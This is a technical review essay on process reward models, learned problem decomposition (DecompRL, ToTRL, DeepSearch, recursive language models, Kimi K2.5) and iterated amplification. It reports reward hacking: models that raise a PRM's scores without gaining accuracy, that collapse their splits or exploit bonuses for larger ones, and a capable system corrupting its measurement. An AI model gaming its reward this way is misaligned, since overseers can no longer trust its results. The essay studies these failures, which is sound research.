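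They trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on MATH, using a 7-billion-parameter PRM, and report average improvements of about 20% and 12% over GRPO on six mathematics tests. These are averages of relative gains, which can exaggerate small changes. For the larger model, most of the 12% comes from AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10% because it solved three problems instead of two. In percentage points, the average gain was about 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one.

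The variants of the smaller model show where the gain came from. The table gives the plain average of the six scores.

| Reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer check, standard GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answer check, a corrected form of GRPO (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6% |
| One PRM score per solution, no answer check | 10.0% |
| One PRM score per solution, only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
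| PRM scores for each step, no answer check | 21.7% |
| PRM scores for each step, only when every answer is wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Keeping the answer check mattered far more than scoring individual steps. A single PRM score for the whole solution produced most of the gain when used only on complete failures, and an improved algorithm produced almost as much without any PRM. VeriGate probably also used more computation than either version of GRPO, because it ran a PRM larger than the model being trained.

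The 10.0% in the table supports DeepSeek's complaint that PRMs lead to reward hacking. When the PRM replaced the answer check, the PRM's scores rose quickly during training on hard problems while accuracy stayed nearly flat. Agrawal and colleagues then scored the solutions with a second PRM that was not used in training. The hacked model averaged 0.51 on the training PRM and 0.03 on the second, while VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models solved fewer than 2% of these problems, so VeriGate avoided the hacking here but did not yet get more answers right.

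### Letting a solution recover from a mistake

Moonshot had objected that penalising wrong steps discourages a model from making a mistake and then correcting it. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, designed a PRM that allows for recovery. For each step it predicts a "break" probability α, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a "repair" probability β, that it fixes an earlier error. If p is the probability that the reasoning was sound before the step, the probability afterwards is

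p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β.

Suppose p is 0.9 and a dubious step has α = 0.5 and β = 0. Then p falls to 0.45. If the next step corrects the error, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, p rises to about 0.87. The probability could not have risen under OpenAI's method, which multiplies the step scores.

This design also lets the PRM learn from solutions without step labels, because training can compare the last probability with whether the answer was right and pass the error back through the earlier steps. Gan and colleagues trained the PRM on a fifth of PRM800K's human-labelled solutions and a larger set of solutions labelled only by outcome.

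They used the PRM for reinforcement learning on 8,000 competition-style problems, again only when every answer was wrong. All versions started from the same model and had the same training data and optimisation budget, though that budget excludes the computation needed to run the PRMs. Average accuracy on six tests was 59.2% before training, 63.0% with GRPO and 65.4% with the new PRM. All of the gain over GRPO came from AIME, where accuracy was 38.9% with the new PRM and 23.3% with GRPO. On the other five tests, the average was about 0.2 points lower than with GRPO. The PRM may help mainly on hard problems, where complete failures are most common, but AIME is also a small test on which scores vary a lot.

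A conventional PRM trained only on the human step labels left the model at 59.0%, slightly worse than before training. Most of the other PRMs also did not clearly beat GRPO, including one that Alibaba trained on far more step-level data, which brought the model to 63.3%. So using a PRM as a fallback doesn't guarantee a gain.

### Larger PRMs and better labels

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained PRMs of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy in choosing among sampled solutions rose quickly with size at first, then more slowly. The researchers also had several language models look for the mistake in each solution and kept only the labels on which all of them agreed. With 400,000 training examples from each source, a PRM trained on these filtered labels outperformed PRMs trained on PRM800K or Math-Shepherd.

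PRMs also helped stronger models less, at least in this study. On LiveCodeBench, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 22.6% with a 72-billion-parameter PRM trained on mathematics and 15.6% with majority voting. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, scored 41.9% with the PRM and 40.1% with majority voting. The study used PRMs only to choose among finished or partial solutions, so it doesn't show whether the same limits apply in training.

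A further difficulty is that the text of a step may not reveal how much the step helped. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, sampled 50 continuations from each point in the reasoning of small Qwen3 models to measure how much each step changed the chance of reaching the model's final answer. In one geometry solution, the model twice began a step with "Alternatively, maybe" and went on to suspect an error. The first of these steps had no effect, while the second raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

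Only about 2% of steps in ordinary solutions made a clear difference. The group trained models to find these steps from the text. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect judge to a score of roughly 0.5 or 0.6. The trained models scored about 0.3 on solutions with wrong answers but at most 0.10 on solutions with right ones. This is a problem for PRMs that try to predict a step's advantage, the reward that Jia and colleagues' theory recommends. Judging whether a step is correct is a different task, which a reader may be able to do perfectly well.

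Measuring the advantage directly takes a lot of compute, because most steps change the chance of success by much less than the error in an estimate from a few continuations. If the true chance is 50%, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 25 points.

Training on outcomes alone may be a cheaper way to get step-level judgments. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a verifier trained only to predict whether a solution succeeds will learn to check the solution's steps if it predicts accurately, can't rely on superficial clues to do so, and is predicting an outcome that depends closely on whether the steps are correct. This could explain why DeepMind's outcome reward model agreed so well with human step labels in 2022.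 It also suggests that this approach will fail where bad reasoning often leads to good results.

### Proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare, because the statement to be proved is already known, so grading it means checking whether each step follows. Reasoning models trained on final answers were at first very poor at writing proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had expert judges grade models' proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and every other model tested earned less than 5%, although several of them did well on AIME.

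In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs, starting from proofs that experts had scored, and used its grades as the reward. The grader lists the flaws it finds and gives the proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and a further check penalises it for inventing flaws. With a great deal of computation per problem, the resulting model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The reward is formally an outcome reward, since it is a single grade for the whole proof, but the grader has to examine the steps to assign it properly.

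Another solution is to have a program check the steps. The proof assistant Lean accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows. An outcome reward based on Lean's verdict therefore depends on every step, and a model can't earn it with two errors that cancel. But most mathematicians write in ordinary language, which Lean can't check.

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used Lean to label proofs in ordinary language:

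1. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof in numbered steps, pairing each sentence with a formal version. It doesn't see Lean's response, so it can't repair its mistakes.
2. Lean checks the formal steps in order. The steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failed step and everything after it count as incorrect.
3. A second model decides whether the failure was a mathematical error or only a problem with the formal code. If it was a syntax error, the model has one chance to fix it.

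The result was 152,005 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs, with no human labelling. A formal check makes a "correct" label very reliable. In an audit of an early version of the data, Claude Opus 5 disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct. But it found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect, because Lean often rejects sound mathematics for formal reasons. The group removed the kinds of failure that caused most of these wrong labels. In the two largest kinds that remained, the auditor still considered 13 of 30 rejected steps sound.

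The group then trained Qwen3-4B to judge proofs, using GRPO. The model writes out its reasoning before it labels each step, and a fixed formula scores its labels against Lean's. For example, if it misses one of two wrong steps but still rejects the proof, it earns 0.65 out of 1. The comparison model was trained with the same recipe and number of updates, but on PRM800K's human labels. The table's first column is the share of proofs in which the model labelled every step correctly. The second is its accuracy in judging olympiad proofs, where guessing would score 50. The third is the F1 score for finding the first mistake in shorter solutions.

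| Training of the judge | LeanPRM's own test | Olympiad proofs | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 53.8 | 74.3 |
| Solving problems, rewarded for final answers | 48.3 | 52.4 | 71.2 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 60.3 | 57.0 | 83.0 |
| Lean labels | 74.7 | 66.4 | 74.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with only a prompt | 78.3 | 85.4 | 84.7 |

Lean labels were clearly better for proofs, and human labels for the shorter solutions in PRM800K. The group admits that part of the improvement may come from practice on proofs rather than from the Lean labels. Training the small model to solve problems raised its accuracy on such problems from 30.0% to 47.5% but did not make it a better judge. When the Lean-trained judge chose among 16 olympiad proofs, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, a small gain over the 32.4% for a random choice. The group has not yet used the judge as a reward for training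 a model to write proofs.

By late 2026, AI systems were producing proofs far beyond olympiad level. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams as an example of AI solving long-standing open problems. It refuted two standard assumptions in computer science, about how quickly a program can find three numbers that sum to zero and the shortest paths in a network. Such results show that the weakness of early 2025 was temporary, but they are no evidence for or against step-level rewards, because the rewards used to train a model can't be inferred from its proofs.

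### From human labels to automatic checks

Researchers kept using step-level supervision after DeepSeek's failed attempt, but they changed where the labels come from and how they use them. Reference solutions, agreement between models, and Lean now provide much of the supervision that human labellers provided for PRM800K. Human labels still have some value. When Gan and colleagues trained their PRM without any, its score for finding mistakes on ProcessBench fell from 65.8 to 56.2, although it remained almost as good at picking solutions.

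In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the case for PRMs remains modest. The best results come from using them only when the answer checker provides no useful signal, and the gains are a few points in fairly small models. The case is stronger for proofs, because someone or something has to examine the steps. But all of these training experiments were in mathematics, where a reference solution or a formal statement is often available, so they provide little evidence about problems that no program can check.

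## Models trained to split problems themselves

Reasoning models work through a problem in pieces even without instructions on how to divide it. Since 2025, researchers have also trained models to divide problems more explicitly, into separate functions, branches or calls to other models.

### When splitting lowers the error

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering a question as choosing one of N possible answers. They argue that the chance of a wrong choice among m options grows roughly as

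c · m^(2/d) · D^(−1/d).

D is the number of training examples, c is a constant, and d is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent input features that matter. With more options, there are fewer examples of each and the distinctions between them are finer.

A chain of thought replaces one large choice with several smaller ones. Three choices among 16 options each can lead to 16³ = 4,096 different answers. The chance of an error somewhere in the chain is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so splitting helps when that sum is smaller than the chance of error in the single large choice. If d is 6, the sum is proportional to the number of steps times the cube root of the number of options per step. The table leaves out the constant factors.

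| Steps | Options per step | Relative error with 4,096 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 64 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 16 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 2 | 15.1 |

In general, the best number of options per step is e^(d/2), which is about 20 here. Splitting works best when every step has the same number of options. A choice between 2 options followed by one among 2,048 gives a relative error of 14.0, compared with 8.0 for two choices among 64. Splitting can also increase the error. With only eight possible answers, a direct choice gives a relative error of 2.0, while three two-way choices give 3.8.

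The theory therefore predicts that longer reasoning helps only up to a point. Nadgir and colleagues tested this by using different prompts to vary how long Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 reasoned. Errors were lowest at intermediate lengths on GSM8K and MATH, but the hardest AIME problems had no clear best length. The group split the AIME problems into difficulty levels chosen to give the clearest signal, and acknowledges that the tests do not prove a best length exists.

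The comparison also relies on upper bounds, which may not rank the true errors correctly, and it treats any wrong step as fatal, ignoring the self-correction that R1-Zero learned. More importantly, the theory assumes that the model can already identify plausible next steps, so it explains why a good split helps but not how a model could find one.

### The structure of models' reasoning

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the reasoning of three open models on Tents, a puzzle about placing tents beside trees on a grid. They used other language models to extract the claims in each chain of thought and link every claim to the earlier ones it followed from. A program then checked the claims against the puzzle. The results are graphs rather than strict trees, because a claim can follow from several earlier ones and support several later ones.

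To measure how focused the reasoning is, the group spreads one unit of weight evenly over the claims that depend on no others, then passes it along the inferences. The score is 1 if the weight is concentrated on as few claims as it takes to state the solution, and 0 if it is spread evenly over every claim. In a graph of 100 claims with a ten-claim solution, weight spread evenly over 30 claims would give a score of 0.52.

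This score barely correlated with the number of tokens (−0.05). Longer chains of thought mainly contained more checking relative to the reasoning that led to the solution (correlation 0.53). Failed attempts scored less than half as high as successful ones, and their first errors came earlier.

So these models build conclusions from intermediate results, in arrangements that nobody prescribed for the puzzle. The details are less certain, because only 75.5% of the 200 extracted inferences that the researchers inspected were fully correct by a strict standard. The study covers only finished models, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning created the structure or the base models already had it.

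### DecompRL

In *DecompRL*, Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026) trained models to split programming problems into functions. One copy of the model reads the problem and writes up to six function headers, each with a description of what the function should do but no code. A second copy writes eight versions of each function, given the descriptions of the other functions but not their code.

A program can combine any version of one function with any versions of the others. With eight versions of each of six functions, the system calls the model 49 times, once for the split and 48 times for the code, and gets 8⁶ = 262,144 possible programs. It runs a random sample of these, 512 per split during training. The method works only if the functions are fairly independent. The researchers analysed 20 splits that had produced at least one working program, and in 17 of them each version of a function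 worked either with all the good versions of the others or with none.

A program earns 1 if it passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. If p is the share of programs that work, the score for the whole set is

β log(p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 0.07, the setting for the main Qwen model, the score is 0 if no program works, 0.68 if 1% work, 0.84 if 10% work and 1 if all of them do. The first few successes therefore count for most of the score, which encourages the model to try varied solutions.

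Each split's credit is the score of all the programs minus the score without that split's programs. Suppose the model writes eight splits with 512 programs each, and only 41 programs work, all from one split. That is about 1% of all the programs, and the score is 0.68. Without the successful split the score would be 0, so that split gets a credit of 0.68. Each of the others gets about −0.01, because leaving it out would slightly raise the share of programs that work. The system credits each version of a function in the same way.

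The researchers first trained the copy that splits problems, then the copy that writes the functions. In a test with a Llama model, leaving out the second stage did not hurt its results. This suggests that the model's main difficulty was splitting the problems, as Zhou and colleagues had found on GSM8K.

In the main comparison, each method generates the same number of tokens per problem. The table shows the share of 279 LiveCodeBench problems for which Qwen2.5-7B produced at least one working program. The middle column is for a version of outcome-based training that rewards success within eight tries.

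| Tokens per problem | GRPO | Pass@8 training | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 15% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 29% | 27% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 31% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 38% | 39% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 41% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 44% | 46% | 48% |

DecompRL does much worse with small token budgets and somewhat better with large ones. At 500,000 tokens, it leads GRPO by about 11 problems and pass@8 training by about half that.

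With the same number of tokens, DecompRL can also test far more programs than the GRPO model. A DecompRL attempt uses about 4,000 tokens and can test 4,096 programs, so 500,000 tokens allow roughly half a million programs. The GRPO model would write about 900. Decugis and colleagues argue that running programs takes few resources compared with generating them, but it still takes time. They estimate that, before any parallel processing, DecompRL takes 11,900 seconds per training problem, almost all of it spent running code, compared with 479 seconds for ordinary training with 16 samples. A user would also have to find the working program among the others. The group suggests using DecompRL to collect solutions to hard problems and then training an ordinary model on them.

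Splitting problems did not help until the model had been trained to do it. With about 4,000 tokens per problem, untrained Qwen solved 14.0% by writing whole programs and 11.0% when prompted to split them. Training with DecompRL raised the splitting score to 18.0%. Outcome rewards can evidently teach a model to use a split well, although GRPO gained more at a similar budget without splitting.

The model did not always split problems the way a person would. One split that led to working programs had two functions for the same job and a placeholder with no clear purpose. As training went on, the model used fewer functions. With only one function, the method becomes ordinary programming, so the researchers regard this as reward hacking. But the reward did not depend on the number of functions, and fewer may have worked better because separately written functions can fail to fit together. When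 the researchers tried simple bonuses for larger splits, the model exploited those instead.

### Trees and search during training

Tree of Thoughts needed a separate program to run its search. *ToTRL* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to write out the tree itself. The researchers prompted Qwen3-8B to use tree-of-thoughts reasoning. They gave it a reward of +1 if it found all of a puzzle's solutions, gave no wrong ones and used the required format, and −1 otherwise. They used only 1,440 puzzles, half of them small Sudokus and half sums in which letters stand for digits. They switched off Qwen's usual reasoning mode for the first 1,080, because the model habitually followed a single line of thought, and switched it back on for the rest.

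The model was tested on kinds of puzzles that were not in the training set, with both an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt and the tree prompt. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, the solver has to work out who is lying.

| Model and prompt | Crossword | 9×9 Sudoku | Knights and knaves | Poker 24 | Make 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, chain | 37.8% | 18.0% | 95.0% | 46.8% | 61.4% |
| Untrained, tree | 37.6% | 8.0% | 70.0% | 48.5% | 60.0% |
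| Trained, chain | 35.0% | 20.0% | 97.1% | 51.9% | 64.8% |
| Trained, tree | 50.8% | 26.0% | 98.6% | 60.3% | 66.1% |

As with DecompRL, the structure mostly hurt the untrained model and helped the trained one. With the ordinary prompt, the trained model also solved four more of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. But the researchers did not train a second model on the same puzzles with a chain-of-thought prompt, so some of the gain may come from practice at puzzles. The reward depended only on the format and the answers, so it could not ensure that the model explored a tree.

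DeepSeek failed to get Monte Carlo tree search to work in training, partly because it could not train a good enough value model to judge partial solutions. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses tree search in training without a value model. From a partial solution, the model proposes several next steps and continues until it reaches final answers or a depth limit. An answer checker gives each finished solution +1 or −1, and the program passes this score back through the solution's steps, with more weight on the later ones. A formula then picks the most promising unfinished branch anywhere in the tree. If the search finds no right answer, the model learns to avoid the wrong solution it was most confident in.

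Searching for a solution to a very hard problem took about 18 minutes on average, so the group mainly ran searches on problems the model had failed in four ordinary attempts. The group stored any solutions it found for later use.

DeepSearch started from ProRL's second version, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Wu and Xuan had also studied in *The Invisible Leash?*. It raised the model's average on six mathematics tests from 61.70% to 62.95% with 330 hours of processor time. Ordinary outcome-based training raised the average to 61.78% with a similar amount of processor time, and to only 62.02% with 1,883 hours. DeepSearch's gain is small, but ordinary training had nearly stopped improving the model. The finished model answers without searching, so the search adds computation only during training.

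The gain depended heavily on the design of the search. A plain version of MCTS lowered the average to 60.27%, below the starting point. The result clearly exceeded that of ordinary training only after several changes to how the program scored steps and chose branches. Because Wu and colleagues compared these variants on the same six tests, the final score may be slightly inflated. DeepSeek's failure looks more like a sign of how easily tree search goes wrong in training than proof that it can't help.

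Whether search helps a model as it answers a question also depends on how the search is designed. *PRISM-MCTS* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) raised the AIME 2025 score of GPT-4.1-mini, which has no reasoning training, from 48.7% to 53.3% by sharing useful steps and known mistakes between branches. Another Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) method lowered the score to 20.0%.

### Models that delegate

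Some tasks are hard mainly because the input is too long. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the whole input as a variable in a Python environment and give the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and first few words. The model writes code to read parts of the input, divide it up and send the pieces to other language models. The code can call these models in a loop, so a few lines can start thousands of calls. It stores the answers in other variables and can combine them without the main model reading them all.

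The researchers used GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for its calls to other models, with no further training. The table compares GPT-5 alone, GPT-5 with the programming environment but no model calls, and the full system. The questions in OOLONG depend on nearly every line of a long text, and those in OOLONG-Pairs concern nearly every pair of entries.

| Test | GPT-5 alone | With code | With code and calls |
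|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about large code collections | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

On the first two tests, most of the improvement came from letting the model search the input with code. GPT-5 alone scored zero on the documents because they did not fit in its context window. Delegation mattered more on the OOLONG tests, where keyword searches can't replace reading each line. The average cost per OOLONG task rose from $0.14 to $0.43.

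People set the maximum recursion depth, which determines whether the models that receive the pieces can split them again. Allowing three levels instead of one raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs from 58.0 to 76.0. Qwen3-Coder, which made many more coding errors, scored worse on average with deeper recursion. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports a reproduction with two other open models, in which deeper recursion led to redundant calls and sharply higher token use.

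GPT-5.2 still benefited greatly from human help in splitting up a set of long reasoning problems. It scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% when it could delegate, and 65.6% when people also gave it hints on how to decompose the tasks. Without the hints, delegation raised its chess score from 36.6% to 93.0% but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6% and its computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. With the hints, it did better than the model alone in every subject.

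Zhang and colleagues also ran two small training experiments. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 successful examples of a larger model working this way. The examples came from unrelated tasks, but the fine-tuning improved Qwen3-8B's results on the four tests above by a median of 28%. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards on inputs of 64,000 tokens, and it improved on harder inputs of a million tokens. In both experiments, the models learned to make better use of an arrangement that people had designed.

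*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a version in which recursion is part of the text the model writes. One marker starts a subproblem, which the model works on without seeing the rest of its reasoning. Another returns the answer to the point where the model left off.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a much larger model that Moonshot trained to delegate. A main model, the orchestrator, divides a task and creates subagents that work on the parts in parallel. According to Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website, the system can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps, with no predefined roles or hand-written workflows. This matches the definition of an agent swarm in *SwarmBench* (2026), which requires that the set of subagents not be fixed before the task begins.

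Moonshot trained the orchestrator with reinforcement learning but kept the subagents frozen. The Prompt Engineering Guide explains that freezing them makes training more stable and avoids the problem of working out which subagents deserve credit for a correct answer.

According to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, the model was rewarded for creating subagents as well as for outcomes. Such a bonus could encourage it to create useless subagents, much as the bonuses for larger splits backfired in DecompRL. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a safeguard called "critical steps", a measure meant to distinguish real parallel progress from padding.

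Moonshot's K2.5 was the only industrial system in the survey whose developer had explicitly disclosed training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Moonshot did not publish enough detail for others to reproduce the training. The next version, K2.6, can use up to 300 subagents, but that number doesn't show how much its learned way of splitting problems improves its answers.

### What people fixed and what the models learned

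| System | People fixed | The model chose | Reward for the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompRL | Separate functions, at most six | The functions and their descriptions | Passing hidden tests |
| ToTRL | The instruction to reason in a tree | The branches | Right answers in the right format |
| DeepSearch | The search and its scoring rules | The candidate steps | Right answers, passed back to earlier steps |
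| Recursive Language Models (GPT-5) | The programming environment, the right to call models, the depth limit | What to read and how to divide it | None specific to this system |
| Kimi K2.5 | The orchestrator's role, the frozen subagents | The subtasks and subagents | Solving the task and creating subagents |

People specified less of the structure by hand for these models than in the methods of 2022 and 2023. Yao and colleagues had to define a step separately for each task. But requiring the parts to be functions suits most programming problems, and letting a model call another model suits almost any task.

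The case for splitting is strongest when the parts are nearly independent and there are too many to handle at once, as in OOLONG-Pairs. It is weaker for problems that a model can solve in one go, where DecompRL's separate functions did more harm than good. The evidence that outcome rewards can teach splitting is good but narrow. DecompRL's model learned to benefit from a structure that had previously hurt its performance, but it started from a human-written prompt with a worked example. K2.5's rewards explicitly favoured delegation, so its results don't show that a model would learn to delegate from outcomes alone.

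Few studies have tested how much a model still depends, after training, on the structure it was trained with. DeepSearch's model kept its small gain without the search. ToTRL's model lost much of its advantage on puzzles when the researchers replaced the tree prompt with an ordinary one, and it then did slightly worse on crosswords than it had before training.

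## What the shift implies for human-structured decomposition as a training scheme

Four years before chain-of-thought prompting, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to train a model on questions whose answers nobody can check. The model's only guidance comes from how a person splits questions and combines the answers, so if the success of reasoning models counts against any human-structured training scheme, it should count against this one.

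### Iterated amplification on one question

In this scheme, a human expert, H, answers a hard question by asking easier subquestions, having copies of a model, X, answer them, and combining the results. H and the copies together form the amplified system. X then learns to give the amplified system's final answers by itself. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the model M and the amplified system Amp(M), and defines the basic version of the method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

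One of the 2018 experiments used a shuffle of 64 items, given as a table of where each item moves. Suppose the question is where the item in position 5 ends up after 12 shuffles.

1. H asks where an item in position 5 will be after six shuffles, and a copy of X answers 41.
2. H asks where an item in position 41 will be after six shuffles, and another copy answers 8.
3. H gives 8 as the answer to the original question.
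4. X trains on the original question and the answer 8, without seeing the subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so H has to look up each move in the table and can handle only two or three shuffles. X learns to copy those answers. With X's help, H can then answer questions about four to seven shuffles, and once X has learned those, eight to fifteen. Five such stages are enough for 63 shuffles, and the hardest thing H ever does is halve the number. Errors can build up, though. If X answers six-shuffle questions correctly 99% of the time, the amplified system answers twelve-shuffle questions correctly only about 98% of the time.

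To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers. In the experiments, H was a short program rather than a person. Christiano and colleagues needed about 7,000 demonstrations from it for the shuffle task and up to 24,000 for the others, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned all five tasks, using roughly twice as much computation per question as ordinary training.

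These were toy problems, and the group says they give no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real tasks. The group had in mind tasks like comparing two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong, then split each of those questions further. Combining the answers takes value judgments, such as how to weigh costs now against costs later, and X is supposed to learn these along with the facts. Waiting to see which design works better would take about ten years.

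The proposal uses the split only to produce training data, so the finished model answers directly and may work in a completely different way. Christiano and colleagues also wrote that if an external measure of quality existed, no human would need to propose a split, because an AI could search for whatever worked best.

### The case for supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought made a broader case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They place machine learning systems on a spectrum, from those built from steps that people understand and supervise directly to those tuned as a whole to produce good final results.

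People often trust a result because of how someone arrived at it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted people to be able to trust AI's work on scientific literature for the same reason. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system would clarify the question, search for studies, discard those that were irrelevant or badly designed, and summarise the rest. A person could check each step without knowing the answer.

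They expected that supervising the process would make AI useful for questions such as the effects of a policy over 30 years, where outcomes arrive too late to train on. They also expected it to remove the incentive to game the outcome measure. A very capable system that is rewarded based on a measurement may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work.

Stuhlmüller and Byun's version does not require a person to write every split. They say the system can split tasks itself, since decomposing a task is just another subtask. The models described in the previous section also split problems themselves, but they learned to do so through outcome-based training, which Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to avoid.

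They conceded that on any one metric, "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", and that structured systems had already lost badly in vision and language. They also expected outcome training to be hard to reverse, because once a developer tunes all the parts towards one score, the parts stop having separate meanings that a person can check.

They hoped that a process-based system could protect itself by having one component reject any change that blurred the roles of the others. A reader replied that the system's maintainers would have no reason to keep that rule when under pressure to improve results. DeepSeek's choice of answer checks over PRMs suggests that this pressure exists. The reader thought modular systems were more likely to win on cost, because many products can share one general-purpose component.

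### The bitter lesson and the argument against amplification

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) claims that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. In chess, deep search beat approaches that encoded human understanding of the game in 1997. Search and self-play did the same in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

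Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling cost of computation. Building human knowledge into a system helps right away and satisfies the researcher. But far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project, and methods designed around human knowledge often can't use it well. He concludes that researchers should build in only methods that let a system make discoveries, and names search and learning as the two that seem to scale without limit.

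The argument against amplification applies this pattern to the events of 2022 to 2025:

1. Reasoning models overtook hand-structured methods.
2. The hand-structured methods lost because people had supplied the structure.
3. Iterated amplification relies on the same kind of structure.
4. Models trained by iterated amplification will therefore lose to models trained on outcomes.

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Sutton make the most forceful argument for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to any reward that depends on a person judging an action before its consequences are known. They write that this usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system can't discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. A system trained to reason like people of 5,000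 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits, and more reasoning in that style would not have corrected it without experiments.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language, as its main example of learning from experience. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. By the paper's argument, a person who chooses subquestions teaches the model a human way of thinking, and the model inherits its limits.

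Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, holds a related view about teams of AI agents. In the Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he criticises much of the earlier work on such teams as too heuristic and not in the spirit of the bitter lesson. His Stanford lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, end with Sutton's words. The slides also report that majority voting raised the MATH score of Google's Minerva model from 33.6% to 50.3%, but stopped helping before 100 samples.

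In the same slides, Brown lists o1 as working for seconds, o3 for minutes and OpenAI's mathematical olympiad model for hours, then writes that "today, scaffolds operate over days/weeks". A scaffold is the program around a model that organises its work. So even by Brown's account, which favours general methods, structure outside the model still extends what it can do, though a later model may make that structure unnecessary.

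### Whether human structure explains the defeats

There is good evidence that reasoning models overtook the older methods in mathematics and programming. It is much harder to show that the older methods lost because people had supplied the structure, since they also differed from the new ones in other ways.

Least-to-most prompting and Tree of Thoughts gave a fixed model an unfamiliar way of working without training the model to use it. The reasoning models that later beat them had trained on millions of practice attempts, so the comparison mixes the effect of the structure with the effect of the training. Studies of learned decomposition suggest that training changes how the structure affects performance. In both DecompRL and ToTRL, the structure mostly hurt the model before training and helped it afterwards. Amplification is a training scheme, so the failure of a prompt is weak evidence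 about whether amplification would work.

PRMs did influence training in some experiments, but they graded steps that the model had chosen without being told how to divide the problem. A PRM's failure is therefore evidence about grading, and two of the reasons DeepSeek gave for it, reward hacking and the cost of labels, are unrelated to whether human decompositions are good.

Both problems could still affect amplification. In the 2018 experiments X only imitated answers, so it had no reward to exploit. But Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications they would instead learn a reward function from the amplified system and train X to maximise it. X could then exploit that reward function much as models have exploited PRMs. OpenAI based its hope of a negative alignment tax on a PRM that had only been used to rank finished solutions, which doesn't show how well it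 would work as a training reward. A reward function learned from the amplified system calls for the same caution until a model has been trained against it.

The scheme may also need a lot of human labour. The model that imitates H has to adapt as X changes, because H must respond to whatever answers X gives. A few thousand demonstrations were enough when H was a short program with one rule for each kind of question, but the group expected to need far more for transit systems or any other problem that splits in messy and varied ways.

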